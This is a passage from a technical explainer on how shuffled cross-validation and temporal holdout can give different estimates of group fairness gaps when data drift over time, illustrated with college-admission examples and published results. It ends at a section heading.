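# Cross-Validation, Temporal Holdout and the Fairness of Models Used on Later Data

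## How fairness is measured on held-out data, and what shuffling assumes

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on records it was not trained on. Developers use it to estimate both the accuracy and the fairness of models that sort people, such as loan applicants, students, patients and jobseekers. Fairness here is meant only in the statistical sense of how far the model's results differ between groups, such as women and men. In the common version, a developer shuffles the past records, trains the model on most of them and tests it on the rest. But the model will be used to score people who come later, and by then the applicants, their outcomes or the relation between the two may have changed. The main alternative, temporal holdout, trains the model only on records from before a cutoff date and tests it only on records from after that date. The two procedures can give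 different gaps between groups on the same data.

### Group gaps from two confusion matrices

Suppose a college predicts at enrolment which students will pass their first year, and offers an honours seminar to those it expects to pass. A year later it knows how everyone did. For 20 students in group A and 20 in group B, all of them new to the model, the counts are these:

| | A, passed | A, failed | B, passed | B, failed |
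|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a pass | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Model predicted a fail | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

A confusion matrix is a table that counts predictions against outcomes, with a separate table for each group. The fairness metrics are ratios calculated from its cells. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here passing. The selection rate is the share that receives a positive prediction, here a predicted pass. The true positive rate is the share predicted to pass among students who passed, and the false positive rate is the same share among students who failed. Precision is the share of students predicted to pass who did pass.

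| Metric | Group A | Group B | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 5/20 = 25% | +25 points |
| Selection rate | 10/20 = 50% | 6/20 = 30% | +20 points |
| True positive rate | 8/10 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% | +20 points |
| False positive rate | 2/10 = 20% | 3/15 = 20% | 0 |
| Precision | 8/10 = 80% | 3/6 = 50% | +30 points |

A group gap is the value of a metric in one group minus its value in the other. The gap in selection rates is the demographic parity gap, and the gap in true positive rates is the equal opportunity gap. Equalized odds is a stricter condition, under which both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must be equal between groups. The college's model violates it through the true positive rate alone. (With numbers this small, one more correct prediction among the group B students who passed would close the equal opportunity gap entirely.)

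Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A college can equalize selection rates by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the example, a perfect model would select 10 of the 20 students in group A and 5 of the 20 in group B. Its demographic parity gap would be +25 points, larger than the flawed model's +20, while its equal opportunity gap would be zero. So a statement that "the gap grew" means little unless it specifies which gap. The interpretation also depends on which outcome counts as positive, because when that outcome is bad, such as death after surgery, a low true positive rate means the model is missing people in danger.

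The sign of a gap between groups also matters. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, generally reports absolute differences between groups, and *FairBED* (2026) defines the demographic parity gap in the same way. Absolute differences are fine for ranking models on a single test set, but they can hide a reversal over time. If a gap goes from +10 points to −10, the disadvantage has passed from one group to the other, but the absolute value is still 10.

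Most models first produce a score, which the college turns into a yes or no by setting a threshold. If the score is calibrated, about 70% of students with a score of 0.7 pass. Calibration by group requires this within A and within B. AUC measures how well the score ranks students. It is the probability that a randomly chosen student who passed has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two students who passed have scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two who failed have 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. The AUC gap is the difference between the groups' AUCs. Improving one of these metrics need not improve the others. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy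 the equivalent of equalized odds.

### Shuffling a dated table, and cutting it by date

All of this assumes that the model is tested on students who were not in its training data. The college has only its past records, say these ten, so it must decide which of them to hold out.

| Record | Enrolled | Group | First year | Fold after shuffling | Temporal holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | autumn 2021 | A | passed | 3 | train |
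| 2 | autumn 2021 | B | failed | 1 | train |
| 3 | autumn 2022 | A | passed | 5 | train |
| 4 | autumn 2022 | B | passed | 2 | train |
| 5 | autumn 2023 | B | failed | 4 | train |
| 6 | autumn 2023 | A | failed | 1 | train |
| 7 | autumn 2024 | A | passed | 2 | test |
| 8 | autumn 2024 | B | passed | 5 | test |
| 9 | autumn 2025 | B | failed | 3 | test |
| 10 | autumn 2025 | A | passed | 4 | test |

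In shuffled cross-validation, the college splits the records at random into *k* parts, called folds; here *k* is 5. It sets aside fold 1 (records 2 and 6), trains a model on the other eight records, and uses it to predict the results of those two students. It repeats this for each of the other folds, training a new model each time, so every student is a test case once. It then averages the metric over the five rounds.

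The dates play no role in this. In round 1, the model predicts a 2021 student's result after training on students from 2024 and 2025. Whenever the model predicts the result of a student in the table, the training set includes a classmate from the same year.

Group metrics can be undefined in some folds. Nobody in fold 1 passed, so round 1 has no true positive rate for either group. Only folds 2 and 5 contain a student from each group who passed, so the equal opportunity gap can be computed in only two of the five rounds. Larger folds make this rarer, but it also happens in real data when a group is small and the outcome is rare. One remedy is stratification, which means drawing the folds so that each has roughly the same mix, in this case of group and outcome together. Another is to pool all ten predictions into one confusion matrix per group. *Cross-validation*, a page in the user guide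 for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that pooled predictions come from several different models and are not an appropriate measure of performance on new data. It also notes that stratification can artificially shrink the spread between folds.

For temporal holdout, the college picks a cutoff, say 1 August 2024, when the 2023 entrants' results are in and the 2024 entrants have not yet arrived. In practice, this choice is harder when outcomes arrive late. The college trains one model on records 1 to 6 and tests it once, on records 7 to 10. Training must not use anything that became known after the cutoff, even indirectly, as would happen if the college rescaled the inputs using an average entrance mark computed over all five years. Temporal leakage is the use in training of information that would not have existed at the time of prediction.

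A single cutoff gives only one later period to test on, and that period may have been unusual. The college can instead move the cutoff forward a year at a time and repeat the test. It then has to decide whether to keep the oldest records in the training data.

| Test year | Expanding training window | Sliding training window, two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2021–2022 | 2021–2022 |
| 2024 | 2021–2023 | 2022–2023 |
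| 2025 | 2021–2024 | 2023–2024 |

An expanding window keeps all earlier years in the training data, which suits a process whose old patterns still hold. A sliding window drops the oldest year each time, and the lecture notes *Intro2TS C01S03* recommend it for changing environments with structural breaks. Dropping years leaves less training data, which matters most for small groups. Both methods produce a series of gaps, one per test year. The series is often more informative than its average, since gaps of +5, +10 and +15 points have the same average as three gaps of +10 but show that the gap is growing.

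Scikit-learn's tool for this, TimeSeriesSplit, uses an expanding window by default and splits records by their position in the table. It is meant for records at fixed time intervals, so that each test fold covers the same duration. College intakes vary in size, so splitting by date is safer.

### The i.i.d. assumption

Shuffling is harmless if the order of the records carries no information. Formally, this is the assumption that all records, including future ones, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each record consists of inputs *X*, a group *G* and an outcome *Y*. Identically distributed means that every record comes from the same probability distribution *P*(*X*, *G*, *Y*). Independent means that, given *P*, knowing one record gives no information about any other.

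Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains why testing on withheld records works under this assumption. Swapping a test record for a new person from the same distribution does not change the trained model, because neither was in its training data, and the model's expected error is the same on both. The average error over the test records is therefore an unbiased estimate of that model's error on new people. The same argument applies to group metrics if the swap preserves both group and outcome. For example, replacing a group B student who passed with a new group B student who will pass does not change the chance of a positive prediction. The test records therefore give sound estimates of each group's true positive rate and of the difference between groups.

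Averaging over folds complicates this slightly, because the models in the five rounds are not the one the college will use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many data sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. Each round also trains on eight records instead of the college's ten, so cross-validation typically overstates the error somewhat (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). It is less clear whether it overstates or understates a group gap. If group B is small, losing a fifth of its records may hurt predictions for B more than for A, which would make the estimated gap too wide. These problems are modest and shrink as the data grow.

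Failures of the assumption itself are more serious, and Seldin distinguishes two. If the training data are not independent, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the theory predicts, or never approach it. If new data come from a different distribution, the measured error estimates something other than the error on those data.

Sensor readings from a ship are an extreme case of dependent records. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel consumption of a Canadian icebreaker from readings taken once a second. They measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) scored 0.99 on a random 80:20 split, but −0.36 when trained on the earliest 80% of the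 same records and tested on the latest 20%. Because the readings were only a second apart, almost every test record in the random split had near-copies in the training set, and the forest only had to interpolate between them. Repeating the random split ten times did not reveal the problem, because the results barely varied.

Some of the fall may come from new conditions later in the voyage rather than from those near-copies. In a separate final test period on the same ship, the hull's depth in the water never changed, although it had varied in training and the forest relied on it heavily. A later test is not always harder, however. Ridge regression, a simple linear model, improved from 0.80 to 0.84 when the data were split by date. The size of the effect does not transfer to the college, because people do not generate a record every second and fuel consumption has no group gap, but near-copies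 can inflate scores in the same way wherever the same person appears in the table more than once. If repeat records are more common in group A, shuffling will inflate the model's measured performance on A more than on B, and the measured gap will be wrong.

Identical distribution can fail even when independence holds. For example, the college's records might all be independent of one another, but in 2026 it might drop its entrance exam and admit a different mix of students. Shuffled cross-validation on the 2021–2025 records would still give a good estimate of the gap among students of those years, but it would not show how the gap changes in 2026. More data from the same years would only make the estimate of the old gap more precise. Using a model's predictions can also change the distribution. In Seldin's example, a model predicts congestion on a network link, and the predictions no longer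 hold once operators use them to reroute traffic. The honours seminar could have a similar effect if it helps students to pass.

### Two questions about the gap

The college might want to know both how large the gap is among people like those in its past data and how large it will be among the people the model scores next. Under the i.i.d. assumption these are the same question, which is perhaps why developers so often treat them as one. Without that assumption they are separate questions, and Chittamuru and colleagues say that their own two splits "answer different questions".

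For people like those in the past data, shuffled cross-validation is sound as long as the records are independent, and it is often better than temporal holdout. It tests on every record, while temporal holdout in the example tests on four, and small groups need as many test cases as possible. A researcher does not need a cutoff date to compare two training algorithms on a fixed population, or to describe how a model would have treated the students of 2021–2025 as a whole.

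Applying a shuffled result to later people also requires assuming that nothing relevant changes, and the result doesn't test that assumption. scikit-learn's guide calls i.i.d. data a common assumption that "rarely holds in practice", and advises a time-aware scheme for anyone who knows that a time-dependent process generated the records. Rudzicz's university course notes, *Train/validation/test splits & cross-validation*, give the more general rule that the split should imitate how people will use the model. Under this rule, a college that trains a model on past students and scores new ones should test it on students who came after those in the training data.

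Temporal holdout still only imitates use on later data. In the example, it measures the gap among 2024 and 2025 entrants for a model trained on 2021–2023 entrants. The model the college uses will probably be newer, trained on all ten records, and it will score students who enrol in 2027. To treat the measured gap as a forecast for those students, the college has to assume that the change from its training years to its test years resembles the change still to come. This is weaker than assuming no change at all, but one test period cannot confirm it.

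## Why the gap on later data can differ: the theory

Suppose the college keeps one model and uses it on two successive intakes. Whatever the metric, the gap between groups, A minus B, changes by

change in gap = (change in A's metric) − (change in B's metric).

This is only subtraction, but much follows from it. If the true positive rate falls from 80% to 70% in group A and from 60% to 50% in group B, the model has become worse for everyone, yet the equal opportunity gap is still +20 points. Drift common to both groups cancels. If the rate falls only in B, the gap widens to +30 points. If it falls only in A, the gap narrows to +10, although nobody is better off. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) applies the same identity to models moved to new data, and concludes that a small gap there takes both a small gap on the original data and a shift that affects the groups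 about equally. So a fall in overall accuracy is poor evidence about the gap. (The cancellation works for differences but not for ratios. When the rates fall from 80% and 60% to 70% and 50%, A's rate goes from 1.33 times B's to 1.40 times.)

The identity compares one model on two sets of people. Shuffled cross-validation differs from later use because its test folds mix students from all years and its training folds include records that a model in use would not yet have.

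### Testing on a mixture of years

Shuffling gives the college one true positive rate per group for all years together. Let *n*(*g*, *t*) be the number of students in group *g* and year *t* who passed, and TPR(*g*, *t*) the share of them whom the model predicted to pass. Adding up the correct predictions and dividing by *n*(*g*), the group's total number of passes, gives

TPR(*g*) = Σₜ *w*(*g*, *t*) × TPR(*g*, *t*), where *w*(*g*, *t*) = *n*(*g*, *t*) / *n*(*g*).

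A group's pooled rate is an average of its yearly rates, with each year weighted by the share of the group's positives that fall in that year. These weights can differ between groups A and B. If the model finds 90% of passing students in year 1 and 60% in year 2 in both groups, but most of group A's passes were in year 1 and most of group B's were in year 2, then group A's pooled rate is higher.

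| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, true positive rate | 72/80 = 90% | 12/20 = 60% | 84/100 = 84% |
| Group B, true positive rate | 18/20 = 90% | 48/80 = 60% | 66/100 = 66% |
| Gap, A minus B | 0 | 0 | +18 points |

The 18-point gap appears only when the two years are pooled. If year 3 resembles year 2, the model will treat passing students in the two groups alike. A college that lowered the threshold for group B to close the pooled gap would then create a real gap in B's favour.

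This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison changes when the data are pooled. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, which *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) retells. Overall, the university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments shown. Women had applied more to departments that were hard to get into. In the college's data, years take the place of departments, and the same reversal can happen. If group B's true positive rates were 95% and 65%, it would be 5 points ahead in both years but 13 points behind in the pooled figures.

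*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), a statistics paper, points out that the paradox is impossible when both groups have the same weights. A little algebra shows why. The pooled gap is the sum of two parts:

Σₜ *w*(A, *t*) × [TPR(A, *t*) − TPR(B, *t*)] + Σₜ [*w*(A, *t*) − *w*(B, *t*)] × TPR(B, *t*).

One part of the gap is an average of the yearly gaps. The other depends on when each group's positives occurred, and it is zero if the groups' weights match. In the table, all 18 points come from this difference in timing.

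Even with equal weights, the pooled figure can be a poor guide to the next intake. Suppose half of each group's passes fall in each year. In year 1 the true positive rate is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and in year 2 it is 70% in A and 90% in B. The gaps are +20 and −20 points, but the pooled rates are both 80%, so shuffled cross-validation would show no gap. If year 2 is the better guide to the next intake, the model will miss 30% of the passing students in A and 10% of those in B.

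The same reasoning covers other metrics with different weights. For the selection rate, each year's weight is its share of the group's members, and for the false positive rate it is the year's share of the group's negatives. For precision it is the share of the group's predicted positives, so the weights change when the college moves its threshold. Pooled AUC is not a weighted average of the yearly values, because pooling also compares students across years. For example, suppose that in group B a passing student scores 0.6 and a failing student 0.4 in year 1, and that the corresponding scores in year 2 are 0.9 and 0.7. The ranking is perfect within each year. But the year 1 student who passed scores below the year 2 student who failed, so only three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the pooled AUC is 0.75. If group A's scores did not drift and its AUC is 1, shuffling produces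 an AUC gap of +25 points, even though the gap is zero within each year.

A developer can address this part of the problem and still shuffle the data, by recording each test student's year and computing the metrics separately for each year. *ABCinML* (2022), a paper on anticipating bias in later data, says the usual metrics come from confusion matrices that "collapse variations over time into a single representation". Computing the metrics by year does not change how the model is trained.

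### Training on records from later

Suppose each group has 100 students with high entrance marks and 100 with low ones in every intake. In 2023, 90 of the high-mark students and 30 of the low-mark students in each group pass. In 2024, the schools that most group B students come from start a preparatory course, and 80 of the group's low-mark students pass. Nothing else changes. The model uses group and entrance mark, and predicts whichever outcome was more common for that combination in its training data.

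| Students in 2024 | Passed | Prediction, trained on 2023 only | Prediction, trained on both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high mark | 90 of 100 | pass | pass |
| A, low mark | 30 of 100 | fail | fail |
| B, high mark | 90 of 100 | pass | pass |
| B, low mark | 80 of 100 | fail | pass |

A model trained only on 2023 finds 90 of the 120 students who pass in group A in 2024, or 75%, and 90 of the 170 in group B, or 53%. The equal opportunity gap, A minus B, is +22 points. A model trained on a shuffled mixture of the two years learns that about 55% of low-mark students in group B pass, and predicts a pass for all of them. Its true positive rate is still 75% in A but 100% in B, a gap of −25 points. Both models face the same 2024 students, so the choice of training records alone has reversed the sign. (The shuffled model is no triumph. It predicts a pass for everyone in group B, so its false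 positive rate there is 100%.)

The model the college uses in 2025 will have 2024 records to learn from, and so will take account of the course. If the course was a single change, with nothing comparable to follow, the +22 points are a poor forecast for 2025. But the model will have no records from 2025, so whatever changes that year will cause errors, as the course did for the 2023 model. Shuffled cross-validation never tests for this, because every test year also contributes training records.

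Later records are most useful where the relation between marks and results has changed most. Shuffling puts some of these records in the training set, so it tends to overstate how well the model does for the group that is changing faster, which is often the group a fairness test is meant to protect. Shuffling also mixes years in the test set, which can push the measured gap either way. The two errors can add up or offset each other, and a four-way comparison of training and test sets can separate them.

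### Which changes move which metrics

Whether a gap changes on later data depends on what has changed in the data. In *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) classify these changes by which part of the joint distribution of inputs, group and outcome is affected. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but people with the same inputs and group have the same chance of the outcome as before. Under label shift, base rates change, but inputs are distributed as before among people with the outcome and among people without it. Under concept shift, the chance of the outcome changes for people with given inputs. Under demographic shift, the relative sizes of the groups change, but nothing changes within them. This can alter a model's overall accuracy but not any group's own metrics, so every gap stays the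 same.

For a fixed model that uses a fixed threshold, the other three have these effects on a group's metrics:

| | Selection rate | True and false positive rates | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | can move | can move | can move | can move |
| Label shift | can move | fixed | can move | fixed |
| Concept shift, inputs unchanged | fixed | can move | can move | can move |

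Covariate shift can change all of them, even when the model is as good as its inputs allow. Suppose each group has 100 students. Half have strong applications and a 90% chance of passing, and the model predicts that they will pass. The other half have weak applications and a 40% chance, and the model predicts that they will fail. On average, 45 strong and 20 weak applicants pass, so the true positive rate is 45/65, or 69%. The next year, only 20 of the 100 applicants in group B are strong. On average, 18 strong and 32 weak applicants now pass, and the true positive rate in B falls to 18/50, or 36%. If A has not changed, the equal opportunity gap, A minus B, has gone from zero to +33 points and the demographic parity gap from zero to +30. Students with similar applications have the same chance of passing as the year before, but group B has more weak applicants, and the fixed threshold misses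 the ones who pass. Precision stays at 90% in this example because every student the model selects has the same chance of passing. If those chances varied, precision could change too.

Label shift is more selective. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where base rates change by different amounts in different groups. If passing students in group B have the same distribution of inputs as before, a fixed model gives them the same distribution of scores, and the same share of them clears the threshold. The same goes for failing students. So the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the AUC all stay put within each group, and a model that satisfies equalized odds before the shift satisfies it afterwards. The selection rate does change, because it mixes the two kinds of student in proportion to the base rate:

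selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

For example, a model could have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. Both groups start with a base rate of 0.2, and group B's then rises to 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
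| Selection rate | 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38 |
| Precision | 0.16/0.24 = 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32/0.38 = 0.84 |

Equalized odds still holds exactly. The demographic parity gap, B minus A, has gone from zero to 0.14, and a predicted pass is now right 84% of the time in group B and 67% of the time in group A. A group's selection rate changes by the change in its base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates, here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity therefore cannot normally hold both before and after a change in base rates. One exception is a useless model, whose true positive rate equals its false positive rate within each group. Otherwise, the selection rates of the two groups have to change by exactly the same amount. For example, if the difference between the true and false positive rates were 0.7 in A and 0.35 in B,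 A's base rate would have to move half as far as B's, in the same direction.

Under pure label shift, shuffling gives the right equal opportunity gap for a fixed model but not the right demographic parity gap. The model's true positive rate is the same every year, so the pooled equal opportunity gap doesn't depend on how the years are weighted. The pooled demographic parity gap is an average of the old and new gaps. With two intakes of equal size, one from before the change and one from after it, group B's pooled selection rate would be 0.31 and the pooled gap (B minus A) would be 0.07, half the gap in the latest intake.

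Retraining changes even the equal opportunity result. Suppose a student in group B had a calibrated score of 0.5 when the base rate was 0.2. Under label shift, Bayes' rule puts such a student's chance of passing at about 0.73 once the base rate is 0.4. A well-calibrated model trained only on later records would give that student the higher score. At a threshold of 0.5, it would predict a pass for everyone in group B whose old score was above about 0.27. Both the true and false positive rates in B would rise, while those in A would not. A shuffled training set has a base rate between the old and new ones, so the cross-validated equalized odds can differ from those of a model trained before the change, even though the shift itself did not affect equalized odds.

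Asiaee and Aryan consider this kind of shift most plausible when baseline risk or exposure changes, as when a disease becomes more common but has the same symptoms. It fits the college less well. If more students pass because the examinations have become easier, students with lower entrance marks now pass, so the distribution of entrance marks among passing students changes too. This is concept shift, even though the college may notice only a rise in the base rate.

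When the inputs stay the same, concept shift does not change the demographic parity gap, because a fixed model makes the same predictions from the same inputs. The error rates and precision generally do change. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) proves this for a case where people alter the outcomes by acting on the model's predictions. In the college's original confusion matrix, two of the 14 group B students whom the model predicted to fail actually passed. If the college tutors such students, six of the 14 might pass in the next, otherwise identical intake. The selection rate would still be 30% and precision 50%, but the true positive rate in B would drop from 3/5 to 3/9. The equal opportunity gap, A minus B, would grow from +20 to +47 points, so the model would be much less fair to group B by this metric, even though more of its students would pass.

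Barrainkua and colleagues say that most real changes are compound, with several parts of the distribution changing together. The types of shift are also hard to tell apart from a single summary figure. In the covariate example above, the base rate in group B fell from 65% to 50%, and a developer who mistook that for label shift would wrongly expect equalized odds to hold. The amount of drift is also a poor guide to the gap. In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) compared 11 algorithms on five data sets and found that the size and direction of the drift did not correlate with those of the resulting unfairness. The identity at the start gives a reason to expect this, since a large shift common to both groups can cancel out, while a small shift near the threshold in one group does not. The gap depends on the difference between groups, and simulations by Yao, Tang and colleagues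 (2025) in *When the Past Misleads* likewise produced more biased predictions when concept shift was larger in some groups than in others.

### Bounds on the later gap

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to giving developers an advance guarantee about the gap on later data. It takes a fixed model, assumes a known cap on how far each group's distribution can move, and derives the largest gap that could result from any shift within those caps. The method doesn't require knowing what causes the shift.

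Under label shift, with two groups, their bound on the absolute demographic parity gap is

later gap ≤ earlier gap + Σ (cap on the change in the group's base rate) × |TPR − FPR|,

where the sum runs over the groups. If the college knows that A's base rate will not move and that B's will move by at most 0.2, the bound in the worked example is 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is exactly what happened. Suppose instead it knows only that each base rate might move by up to 0.2. The bound doubles to 0.28, and the gap reaches it only if one base rate rises by the full amount and the other falls by as much. If both rise by 0.2, the true gap is zero. The bound contains no information about direction, so it misses the cancellation that makes many shifts harmless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and found their bound close to the truth in a simulated population when the groups' selection rates moved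 in opposite directions. The formula also has an awkward implication, which they draw out. The better a model separates positives from negatives, the larger |TPR − FPR| is and the weaker the guarantee.

The measure of change is more demanding for covariate shift. Each kind of applicant has a ratio, its later share of the group divided by its earlier share, and the measure is the variance of that ratio across the group's earlier population. Each group adds to the bound the square root of *s*(1 − *s*) times this variance, where *s* is its earlier selection rate. In the example with strong and weak applications, the ratios in group B are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, the variance is 0.36, and *s* is 0.5. The bound is √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.30, again exactly the gap that opened. It is this tight because the shift changed the shares of strong and weak applications, which is the distinction the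 model uses to select. For most shifts it would be loose. For the equal opportunity gap under covariate shift, most of the work is finding the lowest and highest true positive rate each group could have within its cap. The theorem then uses the worst combination of these rates.

Chen and colleagues applied the bounds to US census data, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they trained on a state's 2014 data and tested on its 2018 data, with women and men as the groups, the label-shift bound overestimated the change in the demographic parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging, since real data satisfy the label-shift assumption only roughly. But they used data from both years to check which kind of shift was the better approximation. A developer in 2014 could not have checked this or measured the size of the shift. The theory also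 doesn't cover compound shifts, because adding the covariate bound to the label bound requires knowing the intermediate distribution.

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020), Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues establish when forcing the groups' losses to be equal during training helps overall performance later. They assume that each model's expected loss within each group is the same in the later population as in the training data. In their version of equalized odds, the assumption applies within each combination of group and outcome. Only the sizes of these subpopulations change. By the identity, the gap in expected loss then cannot change, so their result is not a bound on the gap. Suppose an ordinary model has an error rate of 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, and a model constrained to treat them equally has 16% in both. If the majority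 makes up 90% of the later population, the ordinary model's overall error is 12% and the constraint does harm. If it makes up 60%, the ordinary model's error is 18% and the constraint helps. The break-even majority share is (30 − 16)/(30 − 10), or 70%.

Maity and colleagues also give exact conditions under which the constraint recovers the best possible model for the later population, including that this model is fair. These results all assume that losses within groups stay the same. Without this assumption, they say, enforcing such parity in training is "pointless", because it may not carry over to later data. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict whether the gap between groups will change, since the gap can't change if the losses within each group don't.

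A recent guarantee has a similar limit. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, train models whose fairness guarantees hold across a range of group proportions, without knowledge of the later population. For demographic parity, they keep the distribution of inputs and outcomes within each group fixed. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, and the size of that fall is the demographic parity gap. The guarantee is useful to an employer when the proportions of groups in its applicant pool change, but it gives no protection if members of one group start to apply with different qualifications.

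Barrainkua and colleagues' survey classifies methods by the information they require about the population in which the model will be used, and offers no bound of its own. Some methods need data from that population, with or without outcomes, but the survey notes that no such data exist at training time when the target is a future population. One method it describes needs only the later group proportions, or a range for them. This method trains a fair model on part of the past data, uses the rest to compute a high-confidence limit on unfairness at those proportions, and returns no model if the limit is too high. Causal methods need a correct diagram showing which variables influence which and where the change will enter. Robust methods need none of this information, but protect only against the shifts the developer chose to allow for. The survey also covers theorems, including Maity and colleagues',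 that give conditions under which enforcing fairness makes a model robust to shift, or enforcing robustness makes it fair, but it judges these conditions "too demanding" for most real applications.

Once the 2027 applicants have applied, the college can score them and calculate the demographic parity gap without waiting for outcomes. If it assumes label shift, it can also estimate the base rate. With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, for example, a selection rate of 0.38 implies a base rate of (0.38 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.4, from which the college can compute precision. Asiaee and Aryan prove that such estimates converge on the right values as the data grow, provided the assumption holds. If stronger applicants caused the rise in selections, or the examinations have changed, the same calculation can give a wrong answer, and the college cannot detect the error from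 the selection rate alone.

Before anyone has applied, the college can only look at how much its intakes have changed in the past. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) does this with US census data from 2015 to 2021, though it studies whether similar people receive similar predictions rather than gaps between groups. It measures the distance between each pair of years and certifies the model against a shift as large as the upper quartile of those distances, so about a quarter of the past pairs were further apart than that. The college could set its caps in the same way, but it would need dated records with outcomes, which would also let it measure a later gap directly by temporal holdout.

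## Simulated drift and a test on student records

Real records usually contain several kinds of shift at once, so it is hard to tell which one changed a fairness gap. In a simulation, the researcher decides what changes and for whom. Yao and colleagues simulated covariate shift and concept shift, then looked for the same patterns in the records of 23 community colleges. In both parts, they tested every model only on the latest period, as in temporal holdout, and varied how far back the training data went.

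### One group drifts and the other does not

The simulation covers 50 periods of 5,000 records. Each record has 15 continuous inputs, 4 binary inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. The chance of a yes follows a logistic formula, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the products to give the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). To create concept shift, they moved the coefficients in a straight line from a starting set to a final set:

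coefficients in period *t* = (1 − α) × starting set + α × final set, where α = (*t* − 1)/49.

The coefficients changed by the same small step each period. The simulation of covariate shift instead held the coefficients fixed and gradually changed the averages of the continuous inputs and the frequencies of the binary ones.

In the simulations, a logistic regression was tested on the final period after being trained on the periods just before it, and the training window was then extended further and further back. Without drift, adding periods raised the AUC slightly at first and then made no difference. The AUC also stayed flat under covariate shift alone. Under concept shift alone, it was stable for short windows and then fell steadily as older periods were added. It also fell when both kinds of shift were present, but less.

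When only one of two groups underwent concept shift, that group's AUC fell as the window grew, while the stable group's AUC rose a little, and the gap between them widened. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the groups sharing one set of coefficients, which older records pull towards the right values for the stable group.

Suppose a student's log-odds of passing depend on entrance mark and school attendance, two unrelated inputs on the same scale. In group A, only the mark matters in every year, so the weights stay at (1, 0). Group B's weights move in equal steps from (1, 0) in year 1 to (0, 1) in year 5, when only attendance matters. The groups are the same size, and the fitted weights are the average over all training records, which is roughly what logistic regression would find. "Match" is the correlation between the model's score and the true log-odds among a group's year 5 students.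 A higher match means a better ranking and a higher AUC.

| Training years | B's average weights | Fitted weights | Match in A | Match in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.63, 0.38) | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 3–4 | (0.38, 0.63) | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 2–4 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 1–4 | (0.63, 0.38) | (0.81, 0.19) | 0.97 | 0.22 |

Each older year adds group B students who still resembled group A, so the model gets better for A and worse for B. Adding the student's group as an input would not help much, because in a logistic regression it adds the same amount to every group B score and does not change the ranking within B. The model would need separate weights for each group.

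A developer looking only at overall performance could miss this, because A's gain offsets part of B's loss. In *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift*, Salazar, Gama and colleagues (2024) point out that when one group drifts and another does not, fairness can fall even if accuracy stays fairly stable.

Yao and colleagues never ran shuffled cross-validation, so their simulation does not show how much the gap between groups under shuffling would have differed from the gap on later data. The small example allows this comparison. If the college shuffles years 1 to 4, each fold's model has the weights in the last row, (0.81, 0.19). Its match among group B students is 0.97 in year 1, 1.00 in year 2, 0.85 in year 3 and 0.52 in year 4, for an average of 0.83. In group A it is 0.97 in every year. Shuffling shows a difference of 0.14 between the groups, while the same model's difference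 in year 5 is 0.75. The shuffled difference is smaller because most of the group B students in that test come from years when the model still matched them well.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose group B starts at (0, 1) and converges on group A's weights by year 5. The old records then lower the match equally for both groups in year 5, so the later gap is zero. But shuffling years 1 to 4 gives a match of 0.91 in A and an average of 0.76 in B, a gap that no longer exists in year 5. The simulated result, in which old data widened the gap, depends on the drifting group moving away from the stable one.

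### Why covariate shift left the gap flat

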